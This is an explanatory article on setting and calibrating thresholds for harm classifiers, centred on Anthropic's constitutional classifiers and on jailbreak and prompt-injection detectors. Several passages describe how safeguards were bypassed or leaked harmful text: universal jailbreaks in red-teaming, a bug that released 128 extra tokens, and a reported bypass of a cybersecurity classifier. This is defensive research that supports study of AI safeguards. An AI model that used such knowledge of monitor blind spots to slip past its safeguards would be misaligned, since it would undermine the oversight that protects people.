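# Choosing and calibrating decision thresholds for harm classifiers

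## What a harm classifier's threshold does

A harm classifier is a model that scores text by how likely it is to be harmful or an attack. Companies that run chatbots and other services on large language models use these classifiers to check the user's prompt, the main model's response, or the whole exchange. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system flags any item that scores at or above it. The operator also decides what the system does with flagged items. Usually it refuses the request, but sometimes it sends the item to a reviewer.

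The same classifier with two different thresholds behaves like two different products. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also refuses more students who have ordinary questions about chemistry, and raising it has the opposite effect. Choosing a threshold is difficult mostly because nearly all traffic is harmless.

### From a logit to a decision

A classifier's last step produces one or more logits, numbers that can take any value, positive or negative. A classifier with a single logit z turns it into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z). A logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 3 becomes 0.95.

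Guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to act as harm classifiers, reach a score by a slightly longer route. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe a guard model whose first word of output is either "safe" or "unsafe". The model computes a logit for each word, and the score is

score = e^(unsafe logit) / (e^(safe logit) + e^(unsafe logit)).

With an unsafe logit of 2.0 and a safe logit of 0.5, the score is 0.82. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, because the formula applies the logistic function to that difference.

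The system then flags the item if the score is at or above the threshold. Wang and Li give administrators presets at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and allow any value in between. An operator who ignores the score and acts on whichever word is more probable is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models in local linguistic contexts, avoids this fixed threshold by deriving a score from the first-word probability of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, and varying the threshold applied to it. According to Wang and Li, Qwen3Guard instead writes its verdict as structured text, with a strict and a loose setting for controversial content, so the operator can choose only between those two settings.

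A threshold of 0.5 has no special significance. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which compares several families of guard model, reports results at 0.5 because it is the standard choice. That is reasonable for a benchmark table but a poor guide to deployment, because what a threshold of 0.5 lets through depends on where a particular classifier's scores fall.

### Four outcomes and the rates made from them

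Every item is harmful or benign, and the system either flags it or lets it through. A flag on a harmful item is a true positive (TP), and a flag on a benign item is a false positive (FP). A harmful item that the system lets through is a false negative (FN), and a benign item that it lets through is a true negative (TN).

Four ratios do most of the work from here on:

- The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the system flags: TP / (TP + FN).
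- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the system flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: TP / (TP + FP).
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

A threshold's operating point is the pair of TPR and FPR it produces. An FPR of 1% means that the system flags one benign item in a hundred. People often misread the FPR as the share of flags that are wrong, which is one minus the precision and can be very high even when the FPR is very low.

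The link between them is a short formula, which Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, sets out. If r is the ratio of harmful to benign items, then

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR / r).

TPR is computed only over harmful items and FPR only over benign ones, so neither changes when harmful items become rarer. Precision falls even if the classifier stays the same, because the term FPR / r grows as r shrinks.

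### Ten prompts, two curves

Suppose a classifier has scored ten prompts, four harmful and six benign. The scores are invented. Each row of the table shows the rates that result if the operator sets the threshold at that row's score, so that the system flags that prompt and every prompt above it.

| Score | Prompt | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 25% | 0% | 100% |
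| 0.91 | harmful | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.84 | benign | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.72 | harmful | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.60 | benign | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.45 | benign | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.38 | harmful | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.21 | benign | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.09 | benign | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 0.03 | benign | 100% | 100% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.97, the system flags one prompt, correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.91 adds another correct flag and no false positives. At 0.84 the system flags its first benign prompt, so the FPR rises to 17% and precision drops. At 0.72 it flags a third harmful prompt, and precision recovers somewhat. The last harmful prompt scores only 0.38, and catching it means flagging two more benign prompts.

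Plotting TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal gives the ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection theory). The curve starts at the bottom left and goes one step up for each harmful item in the sorted list and one step right for each benign one, so drawing it requires only the items' order, not their scores, as Flach (2016) points out in *ROC Analysis*. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, which is more jagged because precision can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proved that, for a given set of items, each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other (leaving aside a recall of zero), and that a classifier whose curve lies above another's everywhere in one plot also does so in the other.

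Researchers often summarize each curve by the area under it. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) interprets AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, for medical images as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. The ten prompts form 24 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, and the harmful one scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average precision at the rows that add a harmful prompt. Here the average of 100%, 100%, 75% and 57% is also 0.83, by coincidence.

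A classifier that scores at random gets an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the data. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that a random classifier's AUPRC equals the base rate. The base rate is 0.4 for the ten prompts and would be 0.0001 if one item in ten thousand were harmful.

Replacing each benign prompt with ten copies of itself leaves the ROC curve and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged. But the threshold of 0.72 now flags three harmful prompts and ten benign ones, so its precision falls from 75% to 23%, and the AUPRC falls to 0.59. An AUPRC from a test set that is 40% harmful is therefore of little use for predicting performance on traffic that is 0.01% harmful. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that test sets often have the wrong class ratio. It recommends measuring TPR and FPR well, then computing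 precision for the base rates of interest.

### A million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in ten thousand. At a threshold with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the system flags 90 of the harmful exchanges and about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign ones. Precision is 0.9%, so more than 99% of flags are wrong.

If the operator raises the threshold until the TPR falls to 70% and the FPR to 0.1%, the system makes 70 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 6.5%. The change lets through 20 more harmful exchanges and avoids about 9,000 false flags, or 450 for each additional miss. The FPR would have to fall to about 0.007%, or seven in every 100,000 harmless exchanges, for precision to reach 50% with the same 70 true flags.

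Improving the TPR hardly helps, because a classifier that caught all 100 harmful exchanges at an FPR of 1% would still have a precision of only 1%. Accuracy is not a useful measure, because a system that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

The same problem arises in intrusion detection. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At the same FPR, cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to about 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a detector, and doubted that a security officer would keep reading alarms that were mostly false.

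The concern that people will tire of false alarms applies only partly to harm classifiers. When human reviewers check the flags, precision determines how much of their work is on harmful requests. When the system blocks requests automatically, there are no reviewers to tire, but false positives still affect the people whose harmless requests are refused. For people making harmless requests, the false positive rate (FPR) matters more directly than precision because it is their chance of being wrongly refused.

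Because harmful exchanges are rare, an operator can estimate the FPR from raw traffic with hardly any labelling. At the looser threshold in the example, the system flags 1.009% of all traffic, almost exactly its FPR of 1%. This method fails at very strict thresholds, where correct flags make up a fair part of the total. It also does not work for the TPR, because the operator does not know which of the million exchanges are the 100 harmful ones. The operator therefore has to estimate the TPR on attacks that somebody has collected or written for the purpose.

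### The far left edge of the ROC curve

On an ordinary ROC plot, every operating point with an FPR of 1% or less lies in the leftmost hundredth. Only this region matters for a service like the one above, but it has little effect on the AUROC. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of benign exchanges all score higher than every harmful one, and the classifier ranks everything else perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it catches no harmful exchanges at any threshold with an FPR below 1%.

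A real detector can have a high AUROC and still miss almost every attack at a given threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. One detector had an AUROC of 0.918 against one family of attacks, but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts.

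In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) make a general objection to AUROC: it averages over all false-positive rates, including ones nobody would tolerate. Operating points with an FPR above 50% account for more than half of the AUROC. The paper is from a neighbouring field, the study of attacks that guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. One simple attack they examined was right 60% of the time on balanced data, well above chance, but had a TPR of zero at an FPR of 0.1%. They recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low-FPR region easier to see.

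Many researchers have thought AUPRC a better measure than AUROC. Davis and Goadrich built an example with 20 positive and 2,000 negative items in which the two measures rank two curves in opposite order. The first curve has the higher AUROC (0.875 against 0.813) but the lower AUPRC (0.038 against 0.514). The second curve ranks over half of the positives very high, which is what an operator with little tolerance for false flags would want.

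*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common belief that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC whenever positives are rare. AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives a false positive more weight when fewer items score above it, so AUPRC favours improvements among the highest-scoring items. Whether that is desirable depends on how serious each kind of error is, not just on how rare positives are. If misses are the more serious error, a measure should favour fixing harmful items that received low scores. The paper also proves that AUPRC can favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. A developer who chooses harm classifiers by AUPRC could therefore end up with gains mostly in the kinds of harm, or the languages, where harmful requests are already frequent.

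The choice between AUROC and AUPRC matters less once an operator has fixed a tolerable FPR. Davis and Goadrich are right that AUPRC gives more weight to the end of the list where a strict threshold sits, but it still averages over thresholds the operator will never use, and it changes with the test set's base rate. The TPR at the chosen FPR measures performance at the operator's own threshold and does not depend on the base rate. AUROC remains a fair measure of how well a classifier ranks items overall, which is useful to developers.

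### Setting the threshold from benign scores

Operators usually set a threshold from a false-positive budget, the highest FPR they will accept. Tehabsim and colleagues define the threshold for a budget α as the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of a set of benign examples. To find it, the operator collects benign prompts, scores them and sorts the scores from high to low. With 5,000 prompts and a budget of 0.1%, five may score above the threshold, so it goes just above the sixth-highest score. For the ten prompts in the table, a budget of one benign prompt in six puts the threshold just above 0.60 and yields a TPR of 75%. A budget of zero puts it just above 0.84 and lowers the TPR to 50%.

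This rule uses only benign examples to set the threshold. The budget fixes the FPR, and the TPR is whatever results at that threshold. The realised FPR, which is the rate on traffic other than the threshold-setting data, can differ from the budget because the benign examples don't fully represent that traffic, since users write differently from the people who compiled the data. It can also differ because of sampling error, since only a handful of the 5,000 prompts' scores determine the threshold.

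Flach describes another method, which is to weight each kind of error by how bad it is and choose the threshold with the lowest total weighted error. The operator starts from a strict threshold and keeps lowering it as long as the ROC curve is steeper than a critical slope, which is the ratio of benign to harmful items multiplied by the weight of a false flag relative to a miss. In the million-exchange example, moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one is worthwhile if a missed harmful exchange is more than about 450 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. This method is more principled than the quantile rule, and it forces the operator to state the trade-off explicitly. But the quantile rule needs only benign examples and a budget, while this method needs a defensible relative weight and a decent estimate of the base rate, and an operator may well have neither.

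### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on harm classifiers use "calibration" in two senses. One is setting the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* uses the word this way and calls the benign examples the "calibration data". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on jailbreak defences, also uses it this way when it describes classifiers calibrated to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Calibration in this sense succeeds if the realised FPR stays within the budget.

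In the other sense, scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. *ProbGuard* (2026), which uses the first steps of a model's output to estimate how likely the rest is to be unsafe, uses the word this way. It measures success by the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, and by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. "Score calibration" is a clearer name for this property.

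A classifier can rank items well without giving accurate probabilities. Squaring all its scores, for example, preserves their order, so the ROC curve stays the same, and the quantile rule picks the square of the old threshold and flags the same items. But if 0.8 was an accurate probability, the 0.64 that replaces it is not. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct calibration, divides a model's logits by one fitted number, which also preserves the order when there are only two classes. It can make the scores more accurate as probabilities without changing any decisions, as long as the operator resets the threshold by the same quantile.

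Score calibration also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose that on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, 90% of the items scored 0.9 are harmful. A harmful item is then nine times as likely as a benign one to get that score. If only one item in ten thousand is harmful, an item scored 0.9 has about a 0.09% probability of being harmful, by the formula Flach gives for turning scores into probabilities.

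## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: thresholds set under a cap on false refusals

Anthropic guards its Claude models with harm classifiers that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) described the first of them, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) described three successors a year later. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about which content is acceptable. A language model writes harmful and harmless examples from those rules, and the researchers train the classifiers on the examples.

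Both teams care mainly about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get a model to answer most or nearly all of the harmful questions in a field. They reason that a person without scientific training would need reliable, detailed answers at every step of making a weapon, so an attack that works on only some questions would be much less useful.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

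The prototype had an input classifier that scored the prompt and an output classifier that scored the response as the model wrote it. Sharma and colleagues put robustness first when they set the thresholds, then invited 405 people to attack the system, with bounties of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

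At those thresholds the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If one exchange in ten thousand were harmful, at most one refusal in 4,400 would have been correct. A system that refuses nearly half of its traffic should be hard to break, so the red-teaming result is weak evidence about what the system would stop at a usable threshold.

An improved system with the same constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also did better than the prototype on a random tenth of the red-teamers' queries, where 0.5% of attacks had succeeded against the prototype. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the red-teamers had been working against the prototype, and that nobody had yet searched for weaknesses in the new system.

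Raising the thresholds alone cannot explain this improvement, because it would have caused more misses, and both kinds of error fell. Besides resetting the thresholds, the researchers wrote a much longer list of explicitly harmless topics, trained the classifiers on more data, and added more translated and reworded copies of the examples.

In a separate test, adding training examples of harmless topics improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, because the threshold is set on benign data. A classifier that gives benign prompts lower scores can use a lower threshold under the same cap on false positives, and a lower threshold catches more attacks.

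The 0.38% figure that Anthropic publicised comes from a third system. That system's constitution covered only chemical weapons, so the figure is not simply a further improvement on the 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai and found that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement, the increase was not statistically significant. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

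Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total on the demo. The comparison with the prototype is loose, because the demo had fewer questions and an automatic grader that gave attackers quick feedback, but the result fits the expectation that a threshold that keeps false refusals tolerable is easier to beat.

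The average of 0.38% is a poor guide to how often a working chemist would be refused. Sharma and colleagues selected 1,000 conversations about chemistry from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, which is written to be hard for experts. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is small classifiers' limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

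### Two thresholds under three caps

To set the thresholds of the chemical-weapons system, Sharma and colleagues swept over combinations of an input threshold and an output threshold. They kept the pair with the highest TPR on a collection of jailbreak attempts, provided that the whole system stayed within three limits on benign data:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of added FPR on multi-turn WildChat conversations;
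- at most 5% FPR on single-turn WildChat prompts;
- at most 5 percentage points of added FPR on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

"Added" means compared with the model without the classifiers. Claude already refuses some harmless prompts because of its safety training, so the first and third limits count only the extra refusals the classifiers cause. A pair has to meet all three limits, so the hardest one to meet determines how low the thresholds can go.

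A single threshold would be chosen without using the attacks, as in the quantile rule. But many pairs of thresholds can reach the same cap on false positives while catching different numbers of attacks.

To see the difference, suppose an operator tests three input thresholds and three output thresholds on 1,000 benign conversations and 100 jailbreaks, and allows at most five false flags (0.5% of the benign conversations). The system flags a conversation if either classifier does. Each cell gives the number of false flags, then the number of jailbreaks caught.

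| | Output 0.9 | Output 0.7 | Output 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 0.9** | 1 / 65 | 3 / 77 | 5 / 89 |
| **Input 0.7** | 3 / 75 | 5 / 83 | 6 / 92 |
| **Input 0.5** | 5 / 79 | 7 / 86 | 8 / 94 |

Suppose the operator sets each threshold separately, giving each classifier the full budget. At 0.5, the input and output classifiers each falsely flag five benign conversations. Only two of these conversations trigger both classifiers, so the system makes eight false flags in total, which is over budget.

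Three pairs of thresholds use the full budget of five false flags. A high input threshold with a low output threshold (0.9 and 0.5) catches 89 jailbreaks, an even split (0.7 and 0.7) catches 83, and a low input threshold with a high output threshold (0.5 and 0.9) catches 79. Because all three produce the same number of false flags, the operator can't choose between them using benign data alone. Tuning the thresholds one at a time can also miss the best pair. If the operator first fixes the input threshold at 0.7, the best available result is 83, because this leaves fewer false flags for the output classifier, which makes better use of them in this example.

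The best pair of thresholds depends on the attacks used to choose it. Sharma and colleagues built a held-out set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts using methods they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. They say they ran the sweep on "our jailbreaking dataset", but don't say whether that included the held-out attempts. If it did, the reported block rate of over 95% is inflated, though probably only slightly, because choosing two numbers leaves little room for overfitting.

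*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which studies how to notice when a stream of prompts starts coming from a new source of attacks, handles this more strictly. It picks the smallest threshold on a preset grid that keeps two false-alarm rates under their caps, one for streams from a single known source and the other for streams that switch between known sources. The researchers fix both caps before the final test and use no data from the held-out source to choose the threshold. Because they have only one threshold to set, they don't need examples of the attacks they hope to detect.

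### A threshold on a response that is still being written

An output classifier that waited for the end of a response would hold up every answer. Anthropic's therefore produces a new score after each token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step). Each score estimates whether the full response will turn out to be harmful, going by the text so far. When a score passes the threshold the system stops the response, and it cannot take that decision back if the next sentence looks innocent. So the threshold really applies to the highest score that the response reaches:

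flag if max(score₁, score₂, …, score_T) ≥ threshold.

The maximum score can only rise as a response gets longer, so a long response is more likely to trigger a flag than a short one. Suppose each token of a harmless response had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. Responses on Claude.ai averaged about 607 tokens in a sample that Sharma and colleagues took, and the system would wrongly stop 0.06% of responses of that length. At 6,000 tokens, it would stop 0.6%. In practice, the scores of neighboring tokens are correlated, so the rate would rise more slowly with length, but it would still rise. An operator who sets the threshold on short chats should expect to exceed the false-positive budget on long documents.

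Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. At first they trained the classifier to match each token's score to the label of the whole response. Over the first three-quarters of training, they gradually switched to matching the running maximum, the highest score so far. Training on the running maximum from the start would have been closer to how the classifier is used, but it can make training unstable because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal.

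The threshold also determines how much of a harmful response the user gets to read. The researchers measured this on the outputs from 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked a response, they cut the text at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, then had a language model judge what remained. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts, the text before the cut was already harmful. A lower threshold would have stopped some of these responses earlier, but it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

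A well-chosen threshold helps only if the rest of the software acts on the flag in time. During the prototype's test, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error.

A rule based on the maximum is very sensitive to isolated spikes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues introduced linear probes, very small classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes as it writes. To make the probe less sensitive to spikes, they averaged its logits over the last 16 tokens during training.

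Suppose the logits in a harmless response are −4, a score of 0.02, except for one odd token with a logit of 6, a score of 0.998. Without averaging, that token crosses any reasonable threshold and ends the response. Averaging over 16 tokens gives a logit of (15 × −4 + 6) / 16, or about −3.4, for a score of 0.03. Now suppose the response turns harmful and the logits rise to 2 and stay there. The average doesn't pass zero, a score of 0.5, until the eleventh such token, so with a threshold of 0.5, averaging lets through about ten more tokens of harmful text.

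A longer window makes this delay worse. In the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded least often with windows of around 16 tokens and more often with much shorter or much longer ones. The deployed system uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number between tokens.

They also changed how they train the probe. A harmful response often begins with sentences that could also begin a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe's scores for those sentences towards 0.5. Their method gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. As a result, there is almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, even if the response later becomes harmful. Confidently flagging any part of a harmless response carries a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because a single false flag blocks everything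 that follows. The probe did best with both averaging and weighting, and worst with neither.

### Comparing systems at the same refusal rate

Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that got past the separate input and output classifiers, and tried replacing both with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. To compare the two designs fairly, they had to control for the choice of threshold. A classifier that blocks 95% of attacks and 1% of benign chats may be better or worse than one that blocks 90% and 0.1%, because changing a classifier's threshold changes both rates.

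The researchers set the older system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, then compared how often attacks succeeded. This amounts to comparing true positive rates at a fixed low false positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, except that the researchers count the attacks that get through rather than the attacks caught.

They used the same method to test classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. With every classifier set to a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than a small separate language model and almost as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier that costs far more to run.

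For the main comparison, people attacked four complete systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The production refusals are the share of real queries each system refused.

| System | Production refusals | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost |
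|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 |

The first two systems refused the same share of WildChat, but the older one refused nearly twice as much of Anthropic's real traffic. The exchange classifier's advantage is therefore larger than it appears in the matched comparison, because it had fewer vulnerabilities and also refused less in production. Matching refusal rates on a public dataset is convenient, but it equalises them only on that dataset.

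The differences in robustness are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the production system were as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as good as the exchange classifier, they would find one or none about half the time. Ranking the three newer systems is therefore close to guesswork. The evidence is stronger that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the oldest, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000.

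Even these calculations assume that the queries were independent and the campaigns alike, but the researchers changed the bounties between campaigns, replaced four of the eight questions, and began giving red-teamers sample questions with grading guides. The four systems also didn't all guard the same Claude model, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this has much effect on the comparison of the first two.

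To exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, the researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier puts more users above 5%, which raises the number of counted queries and lowers the vulnerability rate. The measure of robustness therefore depends partly on the classifier's threshold, though the size of this effect is unknown.

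The 0.050% refusal figure comes from a month of "shadow" deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic. It counts all flags, including correct ones. If 0.01% of queries were harmful and the system caught 90% of them, correct flags would make up 0.009% of traffic, nearly a fifth of the 0.050%. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post about the paper, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which can only be approximately true.

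The same post calls this an 87% drop from the original system. That is correct relative to the 0.38% from early 2025, but that figure was the increase over an unguarded model, measured on 5,000 conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons. The drop is about 32% from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design. The production system has a higher refusal rate than either the exchange classifier or the cascade. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute.

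### A first stage that refuses nothing

A cascade saves compute by running the more compute-intensive classifier on only a small part of the traffic. A lightweight first stage scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to that classifier in the second stage. Only the second stage can refuse, so a false positive in the first stage uses some extra computing time, but the user never notices it.

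That allows the first-stage threshold to be much lower and to be chosen differently. In their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues used benign data to set the second-stage threshold, so that the classifier running alone flagged 0.1% of WildChat. They used attacks to set the first-stage threshold, making it low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the system refused 0.036% of traffic overall.

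A cascade of this kind refuses only if both stages flag the exchange, so however low the first threshold is set, the cascade can't refuse more exchanges than the second stage would alone. In the earlier grid, by contrast, a flag from either the input or the output classifier was enough for a refusal, so lowering either threshold used up more of the false-refusal budget.

The second stage cannot recover attacks that the first stage misses, because it only checks what the first stage flags. The TPR of the cascade therefore cannot exceed that of its first stage. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second stage flags 90% of those, the cascade catches about 88%. The operator sets the first threshold using attacks in order to know how many will be permanently missed at that stage.

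The remaining cost of a low first threshold is the money spent running the second-stage classifier on escalated traffic. The first-stage classifier in that cascade cost about a third as much to run as the second. With 10% of traffic escalated, the average exchange cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a second-stage run. The first stage made up 77% of that total, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so lowering the escalation rate would have saved little.

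In the production system, a linear probe replaces the first stage and uses almost no compute. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average exchange uses about 0.055 times the compute of a second-stage run. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which again agrees with the reported reduction. Nearly all of this compute goes to escalated exchanges, so a threshold that escalated 11% of traffic would roughly double it. The system refuses 0.05% of traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalates.

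The probe also has a say in the final decision. For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two logits as

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

With a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3, the final logit is −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. The probe alone would give 0.88, and the second-stage classifier alone would give 0.05. Combining them helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers.

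In the tests on stored data, the researchers chose the weights for each pair of classifiers to minimise successful attacks on the test set itself. The resulting attack success rates are therefore somewhat too low, as they would be if a threshold had been chosen on the test set. The bias is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did almost as well and the production weights are close to equal.

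The paper reports in one sentence that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did. All of them had thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, so the probe must have flagged fewer benign requests of other kinds. Matching the overall rate made the classifiers look equally burdensome to users, although more of the probe's false refusals fell on scientists. The 2025 system had the same bias on graduate-level chemistry questions. To prevent this, an operator could add a fourth limit to the sweep, on refusals of benign science questions.

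### A wider margin for Claude Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives again. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal". The model was much better than its predecessors at biology and at finding software vulnerabilities. The classifiers flagged most requests about biology and chemistry, but fewer than 5% of sessions overall. The intervention rate in late 2025 was much lower, at 0.05%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many queries.

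Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the policy as a "safety margin". The company sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably benign but have a small chance of being harmful, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attack that barely gets past the classifier then tends to reach something in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. In a July post on the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic lists what falls in the margin, including scans of publicly accessible systems and searches for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find.

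The change makes sense if one weighs the two kinds of error against each other, as in Flach's method. A miss became more harmful because the model could give an attacker more help, while a false flag became less harmful because the system now passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user, instead of refusing. Both changes favour flagging more. But neither post gives a threshold or a false-positive rate, so an outsider can't check whether the margin was the right size.

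Anthropic has since reduced the false flags mainly by changing the classifiers. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Raising the old classifier's threshold would also have let through more benign questions, but with them more harmful ones that scored just as high.

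After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity classifier in June, Anthropic trained a new version that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. By September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cybersecurity skills. Its classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5.

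## Jailbreak detectors held to a 1% false-positive limit

Anthropic compares its classifiers at the same refusal rate, 0.1% on WildChat. Academic papers on jailbreak detectors more often report AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how many attacks four such detectors catch when false positives are limited to 5% and 1%. At the 1% limit, none of the four caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although their average AUROCs were as high as 0.96.

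Reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR was already normal in many areas of computer security when Carlini and colleagues urged their own field to adopt it in 2021. *PromptShield* (2025) argued for using the same measure on detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. In that paper's tests, Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the attacks at its default threshold of 0.5 and flagged 2.9% of the benign examples, an FPR the researchers doubted any provider would accept. Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026) compared fifteen such detectors by their TPR at an FPR of 1%. At that limit, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another.

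### Four detectors and twelve families of attack

The four detectors in the Albany study read the internal state of the model they protect, not just the text of the prompt.

- MTK keeps a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the model, it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and takes the average position of the nearest benign ones. A second algorithm then scores how unusual this series of positions is.
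- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, the directions in which training on it would push the model's parameters, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
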